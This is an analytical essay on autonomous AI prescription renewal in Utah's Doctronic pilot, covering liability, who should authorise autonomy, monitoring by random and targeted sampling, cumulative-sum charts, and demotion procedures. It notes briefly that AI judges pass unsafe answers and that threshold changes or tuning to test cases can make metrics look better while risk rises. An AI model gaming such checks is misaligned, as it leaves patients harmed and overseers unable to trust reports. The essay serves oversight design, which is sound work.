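Suppose the AI renews lisinopril for the woman with high potassium, and she goes into hospital with a dangerous heart rhythm. Under review before action, a doctor approved the prescription, so the patient can claim that the doctor was careless, and the doctor's employer will normally be liable for that carelessness. Once the AI has been promoted to act without this review, no doctor has looked at the request, and several parties could be responsible.

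In Utah, every AI prescription is still issued under a physician's licence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says physicians approve each refill either directly or through a protocol they set for the AI. A patient harmed by a refill approved through a protocol would have to argue that the physician set or accepted an unsafe one, which is harder to prove than a failure to read the patient's chart.

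The office also states that the licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with Doctronic's agreement. In that agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a physician who relies on the AI, if she only lets her name be used for the renewal and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. She would lose that protection if she phoned the patient to check. The promise covers only discipline by the division, so a patient could still sue her.

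If 50,000 prescription renewals a year went out under one physician's name and one in 10,000 caused serious harm, she would be the prescriber for five injured patients each year whose requests she had never seen. No physician should accept that role without the power to suspend the system.

A patient could claim that the developer was negligent or that its software was defective. American courts haven't settled how the law on defective products applies to medical AI, and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes the wider rules on liability and malpractice as not yet fully settled. European law will soon be clearer, because a revised directive treats software as a product and lets a court presume a defect when technical complexity makes one too hard to prove. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

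Doctronic's terms of service posed a more basic obstacle because they disclaimed liability for the system, according to Stanford Law School's summary of Mello's analysis. Utah has responded. Its FAQ says that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and the state lists clearer terms on liability among its changes to the pilot. The agreement that Doctronic signed in October 2025 doesn't contain that ban, but it preserves patients' right to seek any legal remedy. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK that "we will take the risk", but patients would be wiser to rely on the contract than on a statement in an interview.

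*The deploying organisation.* A hospital that buys an AI from someone else can be at fault for moving it to autonomous operation on thin evidence, or for ignoring warnings afterwards. If there are written criteria for that move, a record that the system met them all would help to show that the hospital took care, but a record that the hospital went ahead after the system failed would probably be the patient's best evidence. Some hospitals' lawyers may therefore prefer vague criteria, which is a good reason for regulators to require precise ones. Doctronic is both the developer and the provider, so it can't pass the blame to a hospital, which is an advantage for patients.

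Utah's FAQ says that before enrolling a patient, each company must either insure itself or hold malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI. The October 2025 agreement has no such clause, although Doctronic does hold malpractice insurance that covers AI. A start-up that insures itself may have no money left to compensate patients after one large judgment, whereas an outside insurer has the funds to pay and a reason to examine the evidence before the AI moves to unsupervised renewals. An insurer could block that move as effectively as a regulator by refusing to cover it.

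Premiums will discourage careless promotion only if injured patients make claims. Suppose that reviewing 5% of renewals instead of all of them saves $9.50 per renewal, as in the earlier example, and causes one additional serious harm in 10,000 renewals. If every injured patient received $500,000, compensation would cost $50 per renewal and the promotion would lose money. If only one in 20 did, compensation would cost $2.50 per renewal and the promotion would be profitable. With these invented figures, promotion is profitable whenever fewer than about one in five injured patients are compensated.

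A patient who suspects a renewal harmed her also needs evidence. Doctronic promises to log every decision point and make the log available for review, but the agreement has no provision for patients to see it, and it exempts the AI from keeping a medical record for them. States should give an injured patient a right to the log of her own case.

The state has little to lose financially. Under the Act, it isn't responsible for losses arising from a pilot, and Doctronic has agreed to protect the AI office and the licensing division from claims. This is understandable, because few officials would approve any pilot if they might have to pay for its mistakes. But liability therefore doesn't make the officials who authorise a promotion more careful.

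### Who should decide

| Decision-maker | Main strength | Conflict of interest | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows how the system works and where it has failed | Saves money when clinicians review less | Nobody outside can trust its verdict on its own product |
| Regulator | Has legal power and can compare several companies | May want its own programme to succeed, or fear blame for visible harm more than for delay | Often short of clinical staff and dependent on the company's data |
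| Independent evaluator | Can test the system and check the company's figures | May want to be hired again by whoever pays | Can find out whether a system passed, but has no special authority to choose the pass mark |
| Mixed panel | Brings in patients, doctors and pharmacists | Members may want to protect their work or be rid of it | Slow, and no single person answers for the result |

In Utah, a company may propose its own benchmarks, but the AI office and the licensing agency must approve them. The office is not neutral, since its three stated objectives include fostering innovation as well as protecting the public. According to its status report on the pilot, it has also adjusted, "by mutual agreement", what data Doctronic collects. The change sensibly put safety measures first, but a regulator that negotiates the evidence with the company needs someone else to check the outcome.

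Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, complained in July that Utah was mostly taking the company's word, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The outside evaluators and auditors that Utah announced in October partly address his complaint. They would address it better if they were paid from a state fund, even one the companies had to finance, because no company could then replace an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

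Doctronic pays the physicians who handle its escalated cases, so it seems to save money by escalating less. The office says it writes its agreements to prevent companies from gaining this way, but it is hard to see how they do. This is one reason a developer should have no vote on whether its system gets more autonomy, however honest its staff.

Doctors have interests as well. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's report, Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that drafts model bills for licensing medical AI, argued that opposition comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. Some of it may, but that doesn't make the objections wrong. Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical board, said that many patients' health has changed when he sees them again after six months. Smith's income doesn't affect whether that is true, and an evaluator could test it.

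No single body is good at the whole job, so it makes sense to divide it. A panel that includes patients should set the pass marks, as in the sample rule, and an independent evaluator should then measure the results. One named person, such as a hospital's medical director or the head of a state agency, should sign the promotion and publish the reasons, so that responsibility isn't spread across a committee. That person's pay shouldn't depend on the decision. Promotion should require all three to do their part, but any one of them, or the physician whose name is on the prescriptions, should be able to pause the system alone.

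## Monitoring, demotion and changes to the system

Promoting a system to a higher autonomy level makes it harder for the people who can pause it to know when they should, because clinicians stop seeing most of the cases in which something could go wrong. Before promotion, a hospital should therefore decide what it will monitor, how many cases clinicians will still review, and which results will return the system to a lower autonomy level.

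### What to watch

| What to watch | Where to look | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to patients | Hospital admissions, blood tests and deaths in the months after a renewal | Harm that nobody connects with the renewal |
| Missed escalations | Clinicians' review of completed renewals against the full medical record | Facts that never reached the record |
| Patient mix | Ages, diagnoses and drugs, compared with the supervised stage | Changes that the system doesn't record |
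| Subgroup results | The same measures for groups named beforehand | Problems in groups too small to measure |
| Complaints | Patients, pharmacists and other doctors | Errors that nobody notices |
| Refused and abandoned requests | Follow-up calls and pharmacy records | Patients who can't be reached |

Utah's agreement with Doctronic covers part of this list. The company must tell patients that they can complain directly to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, so it can't filter those complaints. However, the office chose to measure core safety first and effects on specific patient populations later. If it waits until after promotion, it will have no baseline for those groups.

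Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. Doctronic received 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and its AI completed fewer than 600. A review of completed renewals would leave out the other requests, more than 1,700 in all, including any that were refused or abandoned, so it wouldn't show whether those patients got their tablets.

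In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. Nonalgorithmic doesn't give the number reviewed, but the rate was at least 5.6 per 1,000, because there were only 2,317 requests in total. Physicians still had to approve every prescription, so they could stop these 13. If the AI handled 1,000 renewals a month on its own and hadn't improved, five or six such prescriptions a month would go straight to the pharmacy.

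### Performance drift

A system can get worse after promotion even if nobody changes it. Different patients may start using it, the hospital may redesign the records it reads, or a new guideline may change the right answer. This decline is usually called *performance drift*.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing separately for changes in the incoming data and for declines in performance. Software can check the data on every request without a clinician's help. But a change in the data may be harmless. If younger, healthier people start using a renewal service, the data will change and the error rate may well fall. Clinicians have to judge the system's actual decisions to find out whether performance has declined, and demotion should normally depend on what they find.

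Researchers have shown that software can detect changes in stored data. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of these methods, describes a study that tracked how much new audio recordings differed from earlier ones in two COVID-19 datasets. Such experiments don't measure how often clinical systems get worse in ordinary use, or by how much.

Few companies seem to be set up to detect whether their tools get worse after deployment. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment, and they describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive. Some hospitals may monitor their tools without a formal plan from the developer, but a lack of reported drift is still weak evidence that these tools perform as well as they once did.

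### What a random sample finds

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 renewal decisions a month, and one in every 1,000 is a serious error. That is 12 serious errors a year. If clinicians review *n* randomly chosen decisions and the error rate is *p*, the chance that their sample includes at least one serious error is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

| Share reviewed | Decisions reviewed in a year | Chance of finding a serious error if reviewers recognise them all | Chance if reviewers recognise half |
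|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 45% | 26% |
| 10% | 1,200 | 70% | 45% |
| 20% | 2,400 | 91% | 70% |
| 100% | 12,000 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

If the hospital reviews 10% of cases, it has a 30% chance of finding none of the 12 patients who receive seriously wrong decisions in a year. It would need about seven months to have an even chance of finding one. Utah's agreement calls for reviewing 5–10% of Doctronic's renewals in the final phase, so at this volume the state could easily go a year without seeing a serious error.

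Finding one serious error in 1,200 reviewed decisions also leaves the true rate uncertain, because that result is compatible with a rate of up to about four per 1,000.

Having a second AI review everything would be much cheaper than hiring clinicians. But *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which eight AI judges were little better than chance at telling an intact clinical note from one with a fact removed. In a study of a children's decision-support tool, AI judges asked for a simple pass or fail passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. Missed escalations usually involve something left out, so an AI judge may be worst at detecting the errors a renewal service most needs it to catch. It could still help choose cases for clinicians to review, as long as clinicians also review a random sample of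 the cases it approved.

### Reviewing high-risk cases

A hospital can find more errors with the same number of reviews by focusing on the cases most likely to contain them. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 monthly renewals are high-risk and account for 60% of the serious errors, and clinicians have time for 100 reviews a month. If they review 70 of the high-risk renewals and 30 of the others, they can expect to see about five serious errors a year, compared with 1.2 in a random sample. Their chance of seeing at least one in a year rises from 70% to over 99%.

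The random part is still essential because the hospital may be wrong about which renewals are risky. If all the serious errors came from the other 900 renewals, perhaps because the AI couldn't read scanned letters, the mixed sample would have only a 33% chance of including at least one, compared with 70% for an entirely random sample of 100.

Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend analysing the targeted and random samples separately. If the hospital in this example pooled them, it would find about five serious errors in 1,200 reviews and conclude that the AI makes more than four per 1,000, when the true rate is one per 1,000.

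Utah's concerns about particular drugs would be a good starting point for choosing the high-risk cases. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed extra safeguards for several drugs on Doctronic's list. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, the AI would ask about bleeding, signs of a bleed in the brain, interacting painkillers and planned procedures. A "yes" to any question would send the request to a physician. Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would see a physician at day 60 and then every three months. Those on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a recent blood test on file.

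According to the same memo, Doctronic's list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, which seems inconsistent with requiring blood tests for some drugs on the list. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, warn that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Reviewers of high-risk renewals should therefore obtain the patient's laboratory results even if the AI never had them.

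### Cumulative-sum charts

If the error rate rises slightly, each month may look like ordinary bad luck. A *cumulative-sum chart* adds the excess errors from one month to those from the next, so that a run of slightly bad months triggers action. The hospital updates a running total, *S*, after each month:

*Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)*

Here *xₜ* is the number of errors that reviewers find in month *t*, and *k* is an allowance slightly above the expected number. *S* starts at zero, and the hospital acts when *S* reaches a limit, *h*. Because *S* can't fall below zero, a long run of good months doesn't build up a negative total that could hide a later decline.

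Suppose clinicians review 100 renewals a month and normally find two missed escalations, and the hospital would consider four unacceptable. A standard formula for counts gives *k* = (4 − 2)/ln(4/2), or about 2.9. The hospital rounds this to 3 and sets *h* at 5. At the start of month four, the developer adjusts the AI to escalate less often.

| Month | Missed escalations found (*x*) | *x* − 3 | Running total (*S*) |
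|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | +2 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | +2 | 5 (act) |

No single month looks alarming, so a hospital that acted only after seven missed escalations in one month would not have acted yet, and one that checked its results once a year might not act until December. If the error rate doubles, this chart reaches its limit in about five months on average, while the seven-in-one-month rule takes about nine. Each would raise a false alarm less than once in 15 years.

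Patients could still be harmed during those five months. With 1,000 renewals a month, a rise in the rate of missed escalations from 2% to 4% causes 20 more a month, or about 100 before the alarm. If one in 20 leads to serious harm, that is five patients. The hospital could shorten the delay by reviewing far more cases immediately after any change. If it reviewed 500 in the first month, it would expect to find about 20 missed escalations at the 4% rate, compared with ten at the 2% rate.

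The allowance should also depend on the mix of patients. A month with many kidney patients will normally produce more missed escalations, and a *risk-adjusted* chart raises the expected number to match. Abou Mrad and colleagues note that researchers developed such charts to monitor surgery. They also cite a related sequential test that others applied retrospectively to deaths after children's heart surgery in Bristol and among the patients of Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered many of them. They propose charting how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge on audited cases, but they haven't yet tested this.

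Charts are of little use for the rarest errors. A 10% sample from the service with one serious error per 1,000 decisions would include a serious error about every ten months, so the hospital should investigate each one instead of waiting for several to accumulate.

### A demotion procedure

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a handbook chapter on clinical AI, recommends that before hospitals switch a system on, they specify what will pause it automatically, who can pause and resume it, how staff will work while it is paused, and how often they will test the pause mechanism. It also recommends that clinical and informatics staff choose the triggers together instead of leaving them to the vendor.

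The table shows how a hospital might apply this to renewals. Its deadlines are invented.

| Trigger | Immediate response | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI acts outside its operating scope, or the laboratory database stops responding | Requests go to clinicians | The software, automatically | At once |
| Any source reports a severe error or serious harm | Review before action for every renewal with the same hazard | The on-call clinician | One hour |
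| A chart reaches its limit | Clinicians check every renewal in that group before the patient collects it | The medical director | Same day |
| Reviewers miss too many seeded errors | Independent reviewers take over the sample | The evaluator | One week |
| A new group of patients starts using the service | Review before action for that group | The medical director | One week |

Pausing the system should be easy, but resuming should take a signed decision, as it does in Weber and Taneja's framework.

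Utah's agreement becomes void if Doctronic fails in its obligations and can't offer an adequate plan to fix the problem. The office's power to require further safeguards presumably also lets it order a return to full review. Writing that intermediate step into the agreement with its own trigger would help, since officials may hesitate to end a whole programme over a doubtful signal.

*Open cases.* When the hospital demotes the system, clinicians should handle waiting requests in order of how soon each patient will run out of medication. Pharmacists should hold uncollected prescriptions with the same hazard that led to the demotion. For a patient with one tablet left, a short emergency supply may be safer than a long wait.

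*Past patients.* The chart also helps the hospital decide whom to contact. In the example, *S* was last at zero in month three, so the problem probably began in month four. The AI completed 4,000 renewals from then until the alarm. Reviewers checked a tenth of these and found 17 missed escalations, which suggests about 170 in total, with about 150 still undetected. The hospital should search all 4,000 records for the hazard, as well as those from the month before in case the problem began earlier. It should phone patients with a dangerous result the same day.

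*Restoring autonomy.* The hospital should find the cause of the failure, correct it and test the correction on cases that the developer hasn't seen. If the AI had ignored potassium results in scanned letters, correctly escalating all of 300 new test records containing such letters would rule out a miss rate above 1%. Clinicians should then review the AI's decisions on real requests for a period before anyone acts on them. If the cause was a failed database connection, the AI's earlier results may still hold, and testing the repaired connection could be enough.

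### Safe-SDL as a precedent

*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for self-driving laboratories, in which an AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. Its six autonomy levels run from full human control to full independence. A laboratory moves up by demonstrating competence, typically over hundreds of operations without an incident, rather than on a timetable. It moves down automatically after a safety incident or a breach of its limits, and can advance again only once staff have found the root cause and verified the correction.

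One of the incidents it discusses shows why the root cause matters. An AI-directed synthesis produced an unwanted by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The laboratory's instrument couldn't distinguish the two, so the system carried on and ended up with a mixture. Staff then added a second method of measurement. The sample rule's separate database query for potassium works the same way.

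*Safe-SDL* is a design proposal supported by laboratory examples, not clinical evidence, so it doesn't show that automatic demotion protects patients. "Hundreds" of clean operations is also a weak standard for medicine, since 300 would rule out only incident rates above 1%. A laboratory can usually stop an experiment without hurting anyone, but stopping a renewal service may leave patients without their drugs.

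### False alarms and missing clinicians

If a hospital has 20 charts for different drugs, sites and patient groups, and each raises a false alarm once in 15 years on average, the hospital can expect a false alarm about every nine months. If every alarm shut down the whole service, staff would soon distrust the charts or raise their limits. It is better for an alarm to trigger closer review of one group, and for the hospital to demote the system if that review confirms the problem.

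The sample rule, which restores review before action after any potentially severe error, has a related weakness in that it leads to more demotions at hospitals that review more decisions. With 1,000 decisions a month and one serious error per 1,000, a hospital that reviewed everything would demote its system about once a month, while one that reviewed 5% would do so less than once a year. Limiting the demotion to renewals with the same hazard, or basing the trigger on the error rate when reviewers check every case, would reduce this problem.

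Demotion also requires enough staff to review every request. At four minutes each, reviewing all 1,000 monthly renewals takes about 67 hours, compared with about seven for a 10% sample. A hospital that has kept only enough staff for sampling would need ten times as much clinician time, possibly within hours. Those clinicians may also be out of practice, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggests.

The hospital should therefore have staff practice activating the switch and running the fallback. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends this exercise and warns that "an untested circuit breaker is not a safety feature." The exercise may reveal that part of the system keeps running after the pause, or that nobody covers an essential role at night and on weekends. Abou Mrad and colleagues similarly advise checking the fallback before turning off an AI judge that blocks unsafe outputs, because turning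 it off may remove a safeguard. If the hospital can no longer staff the fallback, it cannot demote the system and should handle fewer renewals until it can.

### Changes that reopen the evidence

| Change | Earlier evidence that still counts | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The list of hazards and the clinicians' own error rate | The AI's error rates on new supervised cases |
| Different escalation threshold | Results for requests that get the same decision | Review of the requests that get a different one |
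| New drugs | Results for drugs with the same hazard and the same checks | Supervised cases for any new hazard |
| New site | Results for similar patients and records | Proof that the AI receives the same data and that local staff handle escalations |
| New patients | Results for groups already tested | Supervised cases for the new group |

A change that the developer considers minor can still be important. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study in which a new prompt, the written instructions given to an AI, reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one AI judge and 13.1 points according to a judge from a different model family. The same prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by between 2 and 58 points, depending on the model, which a hospital that measured only overconfidence would have missed.

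Doctronic's escalation threshold is an example, since the company told Fierce Healthcare that it could tune the AI to approve more renewals. In the earlier calculation from Utah's results, 87 of every 1,000 requests were escalated unnecessarily and 193 were escalated necessarily. Suppose the new setting approves 60 of the 87, but also 10 of the 193 that needed escalation.

| Out of 1,000 requests | Before | After |
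|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary escalations | 87 | 27 |
| Renewals that the first physician questioned | 65 | 75 |
| Renewals that both physicians questioned | 22 | 32 |
| First physician's agreement with renewals | 91% | 91% |
| First physician's agreement with escalations | 69% | 87% |
| Overall concordance | 85% | 90% |

Every agreement rate stays the same or improves, but the number of renewals that worried both physicians increases by almost half, assuming both would have questioned all ten new ones. Under a rule based on concordance, the riskier version would count as the better one. The state must approve amendments to Doctronic's proposal in writing, but a new threshold might not require an amendment. The agreement should explicitly require approval for such a change, whether or not federal rules require a new submission.

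The state wouldn't have to discard all its earlier evidence. Evaluators could run the old and new settings on the same 5,000 stored requests. If the settings disagreed on 7%, as in this example, clinicians would need to judge only those 350 requests, without knowing which setting produced which decision. At four minutes each, that would take about 23 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 5,000. The earlier judgments would still apply to the other 4,650.

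This shortcut works for a new threshold because the AI's interview with the patient stays the same. A new model may ask different questions whose answers won't be in the stored transcripts, so it would need shadow mode or new supervised cases. The stored requests also lose their value as a test if the developer keeps adjusting the system until it does well on them, so Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend basing release decisions on cases that weren't used to choose the new version.

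The monitoring tools can change too. In one audit of AI systems that write clinical notes, changing only the instructions to the AI judge raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital that updated its judge and its renewal system in the same week might attribute the effect of one update to the other. It can avoid this by updating them separately and having the judge score a fixed set of old cases after each update. If those scores change, the judge has changed. Clinicians still need to review new cases, because a judge can score the old cases exactly as before and still miss an error that appears only in new ones.
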